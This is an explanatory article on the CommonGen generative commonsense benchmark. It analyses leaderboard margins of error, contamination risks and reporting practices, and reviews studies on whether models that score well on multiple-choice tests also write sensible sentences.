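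1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 900) = 0.033

or 3.3 points either way.

The real margin is wider because the comparisons are not independent. AllenAI's 900 human sentences belong to 400 concept-sets, and a system that writes one bad sentence for a set will probably lose to every human sentence for it. The usual correction multiplies the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of comparisons per concept-set, here 2.25 on average, and r is the correlation between verdicts on the same sentence. If r is 0.5, the margin grows to 4.2 points. If the verdicts always agree, it is 4.9 points, the same as for 400 independent comparisons.

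The leaders' rates of 50.78, 50.44 and 49.78 percent are well within this margin. The last column below recalculates the overall score as if all three had won or tied exactly half their comparisons.

| System | Won or tied, out of 900 | Overall score | Overall score with a 50% win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 454 | 45.11 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 457 | 44.08 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 448 | 38.06 | 38.2 |

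Separate margins can hide a real difference between systems that faced the same opponents. A more sensitive test uses only the comparisons in which two systems had different results. Let b be the number in which only the first system won or tied, and c the number in which only the second did. The difference is statistically significant, by the usual 5 percent standard, if

|b − c| ÷ √(b + c) > 1.96

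GPT-4 Turbo leads GPT-3.5 by nine comparisons, so b − c is 9. This lead passes the test only if b + c is at most about 21, which means that the two models had the same result in at least 879 of the 900 comparisons. That is very unlikely for two models that write different sentences, and their results already differ in one of the four examples that AllenAI prints. GPT-4 Turbo leads GPT-4 by only three comparisons. That lead can't pass the test, because even if GPT-4 had never succeeded where GPT-4 Turbo failed, the formula would give only 3 ÷ √3, or 1.73.

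GPT-3.5 scores lower overall than the two GPT-4 versions, almost entirely because of the word checks. Its score hardly changes if all three models are given the same win-or-tie rate. GPT-4 used every concept as the right part of speech in 91.78 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 83.00 percent. This 8.8-point gap is larger than the margin of error, which is about 4.6 points even if the test is counted as only 400 independent sentences. The table is good evidence that GPT-3.5 followed the word requirements less reliably, but not that its scenes were less sensible. The two GPT-4 versions differ by only 1.7 points on the same check, which could be chance.

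### What the models may already have read

A test is contaminated if a model's training data included its answers or something close to them. CommonGen is at risk because its concept-sets come from public caption collections, so for each test item there is probably at least one sentence online that already combines the words in a real scene.

Models may also have been trained on the task itself. Sakai and colleagues took their six instructions from FLAN, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions for training language models. A model's training on FLAN may have included many CommonGen exercises, even if the researchers who later test it do no fine-tuning on CommonGen themselves.

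It is unclear whether such practice would raise or lower the scores. It could teach a model the caption style that scores well on overlap metrics, but the judge rated as many of Zhang and colleagues' models worse as better after training on CommonGen's captions. A system that has seen the actual references has a clearer advantage, because repeating a human sentence word for word should earn at least a tie, which counts as a success.

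AllenAI hides the lite set's 900 human sentences to prevent this. Developers submit the program that runs their model, and a maintainer does the scoring. The protection is useful but incomplete, because four of the sentences appear as examples on the dataset's page and the original captions are still on the web.

Later studies didn't use the official scoring. Lyu and colleagues ran the comparisons themselves, and their paper includes the human-written sentence for one item, about a boy waiting at a table for his food. Zhang and colleagues mention four references per test set, which matches version 1.0 rather than version 1.1, which has five. Keeping the official references hidden therefore gives little assurance about the scores in these papers.

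Researchers can check the data they add for overlap with the test set. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.6 percent of the three-concept combinations in CommonSyn don't occur in CommonGen's test set. This is a sensible precaution for fine-tuning, but it doesn't cover the models' pre-training data. To test for overlap there, researchers could write new concept-sets from scenes that nobody has captioned and see whether a model's score drops. A drop could also mean that the new sets are harder, so people would need to write sentences for both the old and new sets as a control.

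### The state of the leaderboards

The newest entry on USC INK Lab's SPICE leaderboard, CoNT with T5-Base, dates from 17 October 2022. It is also the least credible, because its scores of 31.962, 15.128 and 28.855 match T5-Large's to the third decimal place on all three metrics. USC INK Lab no longer maintains this table and directs developers to CommonGen-Eval.

That successor is inactive too. Ai2 last updated its code on 21 March 2024, and the public record for June 2026 shows no changes in the preceding year. The published leaderboard tables also differ. USC INK Lab lists eleven systems, but the dataset's page lists ten, omitting Pallas-0.5.

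Hidden references make this neglect more harmful, because a new model can get an official score only if a maintainer runs the evaluation. If the references were public, anyone could score a new model and publish a comparable result.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models, and CommonGen is not among them. Deveci and Ataman also found that these companies adopted no new commonsense benchmarks after 2023, while tests of programming and tool use multiplied. They suggest that commercial uses may have influenced the choice. Companies also tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it, but that can't explain CommonGen's absence, since none of the three had used it.

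### What is known about current models

The newest general-purpose models with published CommonGen scores appear to be DeepSeek-V3.2 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Lyu and colleagues report win-or-tie rates of 67.34 percent for DeepSeek without its reasoning mode, 41.96 percent for Gemini, and 53.02 percent for GPT-4o. Each rate matches a whole number of wins or ties out of 398, so the researchers probably made about one comparison for each concept-set in the lite version. If so, the margin of error on each rate is just under five points, and the differences between the three models are too large to be due to chance.

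The differences in score could still come from the test conditions. In the same study, Gemini solved 49.80 percent of the competition mathematics problems in MATH500 and DeepSeek solved 55.80 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B, a far smaller and older model, solved 54.60 percent. The prompt, the answer format or a limit on length probably held the stronger models back, since it is hard to believe that Gemini is worse at mathematics than Qwen or that DeepSeek is barely better. The same problem may have affected Gemini's CommonGen score, so 41.96 percent is weak evidence that it writes less sensible sentences than GPT-4o.

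OpenAI's GPT-6 models and the current Claude and Gemini models appear to have no published CommonGen scores, but researchers still give new models multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge. *General Decision Models* (2026), for example, includes two GPT-6 models in a comparison on 200 CommonsenseQA questions. With so small a sample, an accuracy of 90 percent has a margin of error of about four points.

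Nobody can therefore give a current frontier model's place on the CommonGen leaderboard. The lack of results doesn't mean that the task is difficult for these models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 used every required word in 97.44 percent of cases, close to the human rate of 99.00 percent, and much stronger models have followed. If tested, they would probably leave out few words. Their win-or-tie rate is harder to predict because it also depends on how strongly the judge prefers short sentences and ordinary scenes.

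### What to report with a CommonGen score

The cases above suggest what readers need to know before they compare a score with another.

- **Test items and references.** Researchers should give the number of concept-sets, the source of the human sentences and their version. Otherwise, readers can mistake 400 lite items for the full test or rank KG-BART above RE-T5.
- **Separate results for each measure.** Coverage needs a definition, and the win-or-tie rate should appear on its own. GPT-3.5's overall score would otherwise suggest that the judge liked its sentences less than GPT-4's.
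- **Training on the task.** This includes CommonGen, CommonSyn and instruction collections such as FLAN, as far as the researchers know what the model was trained on.
- **The full prompt and answer format.** The two scores for Qwen-2.5-7B differ by 16.5 points, and readers need both to look for the cause.
- **Decoding settings and average length.** Temperature, beam size and reduced precision may all affect the result, as Mixtral's two coverage figures suggest. Length matters because the judge has a rule about it.
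- **The judge's dated version, its instructions and the share of ties.** The judges in *MCP-Atlas* moved one model from second place to fifth, and a system as good as people scores above 50 percent whenever there are ties.
- **A margin of error based on concept-sets.** Counting 900 comparisons as independent makes the margin too narrow.

Researchers should also publish the sentences their systems generate. The lite version needs only 400 short sentences per system, which fit in a small file. Anyone could then apply another definition of coverage or have a newer judge score old and new systems together, even if the original models were no longer available.

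## Whether models that choose well also write well

The newest models have many multiple-choice scores and almost no CommonGen scores, so it would help if multiple-choice scores predicted CommonGen scores. One view is that a model uses the same everyday knowledge to pick answers and to write sentences. If so, the models that choose best will also write best, and researchers can rely on multiple-choice tests, which are easier to run. The other view, which Lin and colleagues took when they introduced CommonGen, is that choosing and writing are partly separate skills, so each needs its own test.

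The best evidence would be a table of many models' scores on multiple-choice and writing tests of the same everyday knowledge, but no such table appears to exist. The available studies are less direct. For example, they train a model to write and then test how well it chooses answers.

### Written scenes can help a model choose

Lin and colleagues tested whether CommonGen models could help with CommonsenseQA. They made five concept-sets for each question by combining its nouns and verbs with those in each of its five options. A model trained on CommonGen wrote a sentence for each set. A second model, RoBERTa, received each option with the question and the matching sentence, and learned to score the options.

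One question asks what people aim to do at work. For the correct option, *complete job*, T5 generated text about people who work to complete a job and achieve a goal. For *wear hats*, it generated text about people in hats aiming their guns at each other on a construction site, an absurd scene that suggests the option is wrong.

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on CommonsenseQA's development set, in percent, beside each writing model's own CommonGen scores. (The T5 scores assume that Lin and colleagues used the larger version.)

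| Model that wrote the sentences | SPICE | Average coverage | RoBERTa's best accuracy | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.9 | 76.0 |
| T5 | 28.86 | 95.29 | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| BART | 28.00 | 97.35 | 77.1 | 76.6 |
| UniLM | 27.43 | 89.19 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| BERT-Gen | 24.82 | 86.06 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| ConstLeven | 20.05 | 94.51 | 75.2 | 74.2 |

The rise from 76.9 to 78.4 percent, which Lin and colleagues call a large margin, is a gain of only 18 questions on a development set of 1,221. By the paired test used earlier for CommonGen's leaders, it is statistically significant only if one version of RoBERTa was right and the other wrong on at most 84 questions. Each figure also comes from a single training run. But Lin and colleagues chose the training settings and random seed that worked best for RoBERTa without the added sentences, which probably understates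 the benefit of adding them.

T5's sentences had a steadier effect. RoBERTa was more accurate with them than without them at 58 of the 60 points measured during training. It also reached about 75 percent accuracy in 550 training steps instead of 1,250.

The quality of the sentences seems to matter. By the end of training, the three writing models with the highest SPICE scores had all raised RoBERTa's accuracy, and the two with the lowest had reduced it. Coverage was a poor predictor of this effect, since ConstLeven used nearly as many of the required words as T5, but its sentences lowered accuracy the most.

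This experiment links the two skills only loosely, because T5 wrote the scenes and RoBERTa chose the answers. A good scene evidently contains information that helps with choosing, but the experiment doesn't show that T5 would have chosen well or that RoBERTa would have written well.

### Training a model to write can make it worse at choosing

A more direct test is to give the same model both tasks. Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B either on CommonGen's captions or on CommonSyn, the dataset that a language model wrote. They tested each version, without worked examples, on three multiple-choice benchmarks: CommonsenseQA; CommonsenseQA 2.0, which consists of yes-or-no questions; and PIQA, which asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal. The figures below are percentages.

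| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonGen win-or-tie rate | CommonsenseQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.0 | 70.3 | 51.8 | 69.2 |
| Trained on captions | 31.7 | 53.6 | 60.4 | 67.0 |
| Trained on CommonSyn | 47.3 | 70.8 | 49.0 | 71.3 |
| Guessing | – | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Training on the captions improved the model's CommonGen sentences but lowered its CommonsenseQA accuracy by almost 17 points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had learned before. The results on the other two benchmarks don't fit that description well, because a general loss of everyday knowledge should have lowered them too. PIQA accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 accuracy rose by 8.6 points.

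The rise on CommonsenseQA 2.0 is hard to interpret too. Before the extra training, the model scored barely above chance, which is odd for a model that did well on the other two tests. It may have given the same answer, yes or no, to nearly every question. If so, the training could have raised its score just by making its answers more varied.

### Lost knowledge or lost answer format

Another explanation for the CommonsenseQA result is that the model sometimes answered in the wrong form, because the captions had taught it to respond with a descriptive sentence. If it did this on about 24 percent of the questions and the scorer counted those responses as wrong, its accuracy would fall from 70.3 to 53.6 percent with no loss of knowledge.

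The model's behaviour on other writing tasks makes this plausible. The caption-trained model's win-or-tie rate against human story endings fell from 87.2 to 43.0 percent. When asked to end a story in which Harriet reads a mystery all evening and quietly closes the book, it described the picture on the book's cover. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to "format overfitting". But some of its errors were failures of reasoning. When told that Timmy ran to class and later found out that he had failed, it wrote that he got to his exam on time and passed.

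Zhang and colleagues don't report how they obtained the model's choices. If the model had to write out its answer, a failure to answer in the required format could explain much of the drop. Counting the responses that named no option would help show how much. If they instead compared the probabilities of the options, the model couldn't have answered in the wrong format, but the training could still have changed which wordings it found probable.

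Training the model on CommonSyn, which has the same kind of task and more sentences in total, raised its CommonsenseQA accuracy by half a point. Learning to write sentences from keywords therefore doesn't in itself make a model worse at choosing. Something about the captions lowered accuracy, perhaps that they include fragments and tend to describe images.

The CommonSyn result is also the clearest sign that one score can change without the other. The win-or-tie rate more than doubled, while average accuracy on the three multiple-choice tests went from 63.8 to 63.7 percent. The model may not have learned anything new about everyday life. Before the training, it tended to write long sentences, and only 84.7 percent of its sentences used every concept. Afterwards, 94.5 percent did. The judge rates short, complete sentences higher, so the improvement may come largely from following the task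 more closely.

### The same questions with and without options

Chandak and colleagues used answer matching to compare the same models with and without answer options. Removing the options from GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, lowered accuracy by over 20 percent across the models, and the best ones then scored 60 percent. Lucky guesses can explain part of the difference.

The ranking of the 17 models also changed. GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to answer freely. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro, as WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout did on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest the models that rose had an advantage because their developers typically optimize them for chat.

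The grading probably didn't cause these changes, since the free-answer rankings stayed highly stable with three different matchers. Chance probably explains some of the smaller changes. Only 126 GPQA-Diamond questions remained after filtering, so a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 8.6 points. But some of the changes were statistically significant.

It is unclear how far this carries over to commonsense questions. In a science question, the options can help with the hardest part, because a model can check a calculation against them or work backwards from each one. Everyday questions need little calculation. A model that picks *bridge* as the place to stand and watch falling water could probably have thought of a bridge, or somewhere equally good, without the options. Removing them might therefore lower its performance less.

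A free answer to a CommonsenseQA question is usually a word or a phrase. A model that always answered well would still have to combine four or five concepts into a scene to do well on CommonGen. The GPQA-Diamond result shows that changing a test's format can change how models rank, but not how much the ranking would change on tests of everyday knowledge.

### The Generative AI Paradox and later replies

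An earlier study did compare the two formats on commonsense questions, with people marking the free answers. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Its hypothesis is about how models compare with people. If a person and a model write equally well on a task t, the person should understand the task better:

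g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is the score for writing, u is the score for understanding and ε is a reasonably large margin. The researchers measured understanding partly by having the model choose from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing, and on seven of them both models did.

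This is compatible with Chandak and colleagues' finding that models did better with options than without, because the two results use different baselines. Suppose a model scores 90 percent at writing and 92 at choosing, while people score 85 and 97. The model chooses better than it writes, as in Chandak and colleagues' results, but it also scores higher than people at writing and lower at choosing.

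The human writing score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because online workers judged the reference answers that came with each dataset rather than new answers written for the study. The score therefore partly reflects the quality of the data. On HellaSwag, which contains many faulty texts, GPT-4 may have been compared with badly cut captions. The people who chose answers also hadn't written the references, so the study can't show how closely choosing well and writing well go together in one person.

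The gap between choosing and writing also depends on how hard the wrong options are to rule out. When GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a news article, it was right 100 percent of the time with easy wrong options and 19 percent of the time with hard ones, although its ability to write summaries was the same in both cases.

In a second experiment, the models answered questions about texts they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

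*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes a similar problem when models mark answers. GPT-4 could answer a question correctly and then mark the same answer as wrong. It could also correctly mark an answer to a question it had got wrong itself. So a model that writes good CommonGen sentences may not be good at judging them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, changed the set-up. They pointed out that the correct option in a multiple-choice test may be something the model would never have written. They had each model write several answers to a question and then pick the best one, and calculated

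gain from choosing = score of the chosen answer − score of a randomly picked answer

In 54 of 56 experiments, letting a model choose among its own answers was not significantly better than picking one at random. When Llama 2 7B answered trivia questions, its randomly picked answers were right 37.1 percent of the time, while the ones it chose were right 20.2 percent of the time.

These results don't show that models are equally good at both tasks. The method measures skill at choosing only on questions where a model has produced both right and wrong answers, because otherwise its choice makes no difference. The tasks covered mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, but not everyday scenes. All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Current reasoning models can work through an answer before choosing, which may change how well they choose relative to how well they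 write.

### KoCommonGEN v2: a writing task turned into a choice

Researchers in South Korea converted the CommonGen task into a multiple-choice test. In their earlier benchmark, Korean CommonGEN, models wrote sentences. Seo, Park and colleagues (2023) report in *Korean Commonsense Reasoning Evaluation for Large Language Models* that large models such as GPT-3 had already scored above Korean CommonGEN's human upper bound. If that bound came from overlap metrics, as CommonGen's did, scoring above it doesn't mean the models wrote better than people.

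*KoCommonGEN v2* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaced the writing task with 847 four-option questions, partly to standardize evaluation. In one question, translated into English, the concepts are *I*, *moral*, *give*, *topic* and *lecture*. The correct option is "I did not give a lecture on a moral topic", and a wrong one is "Moral topic makes me lecture." The researchers wrote the wrong options by altering the correct sentence. People averaged about 84 percent, and GPT-4 scored 74.5 percent when given two worked examples. The open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, averaged about 42 percent.

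The conversion kept the concept-sets, and models still have to work out how the concepts relate. It also made some errors much easier to detect. In a question about South Korea's Liberation Day, the options differ only in the date. An overlap metric would give a sentence with the wrong date nearly full marks, but choosing that sentence in the multiple-choice test counts as an error. Each question also targets one of seven types of error, so the results show where a model is weak. Questions about numbers were the hardest for the open models, which averaged about 29 percent on them, barely above chance.

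A multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to invent a scene, add a suitable person or place, or include every concept. It also gives no credit for a good sentence that the researchers didn't think of. Some of the wrong options leave out a concept or have unnatural word order, so a model can reject them without checking whether the scene makes sense. And a model that rejects "Moral topic makes me lecture" might still write something just as odd.

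The new format also made the scores depend on how the model gives its answer. In the main experiment, Seo and colleagues scored each option by the probability of its number and sentence together. When they changed the task to predicting only the number, most of the open models fell to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. Without worked examples, KoGPT2 fell from 54.6 to 24.8 percent and Mistral 7B from 55.6 to 43.9, while Llama 2 13B stayed at about 46. The models had not changed, so these drops came from the answer format alone. This makes it more believable that a loss of format contributed to Llama-3.1-8B's fall on CommonsenseQA.

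Comparing scores on the old and new Korean tests can't isolate the effect of the format change, because Seo and colleagues also rebuilt the content. The new version includes proverbs, offensive statements and historical facts, such as who created the Korean alphabet. A Korean leaderboard used this version only briefly. The paper appeared in August 2024, and by October *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (2024) had replaced all of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

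### What a score in one format says about the other

A high multiple-choice score is some reason to expect sensible writing, because both tasks use facts about everyday life. The score is a better guide to large differences between models than to small ones. If two models are a few points apart on CommonsenseQA, their scores are little help in predicting which would write better sentences, since changing the format changed the models' ranking even when the science questions were identical.

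A low multiple-choice score is harder to interpret. KoGPT2 seemed to be guessing when it had to answer with only a number, but did much better when the answer included the sentence. Before concluding that a model lacks everyday knowledge, researchers should check that it can use the answer format.

Performance on one format is least reliable as a guide to performance on the other after fine-tuning. Training Llama-3.1-8B on captions raised its CommonGen scores but lowered its CommonsenseQA scores, so a reader who saw only one set of scores could not tell that the results conflicted. Anyone who trains a model on one format therefore needs to test it on both.

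Researchers could test how closely choosing and writing are linked by giving many models both tasks on the same concept-sets. Each model would write a sentence for a set, then choose between two finished sentences for it. For the frisbee set, one sentence could have a girl throwing the frisbee to her dog, and the other could have her throwing the dog to the frisbee. Both tasks would then require the same knowledge. If the models that chose best also wrote the fewest absurd sentences, a multiple-choice test could reasonably stand in for a writing test. It could not if models always rejected absurd sentences but sometimes wrote them.
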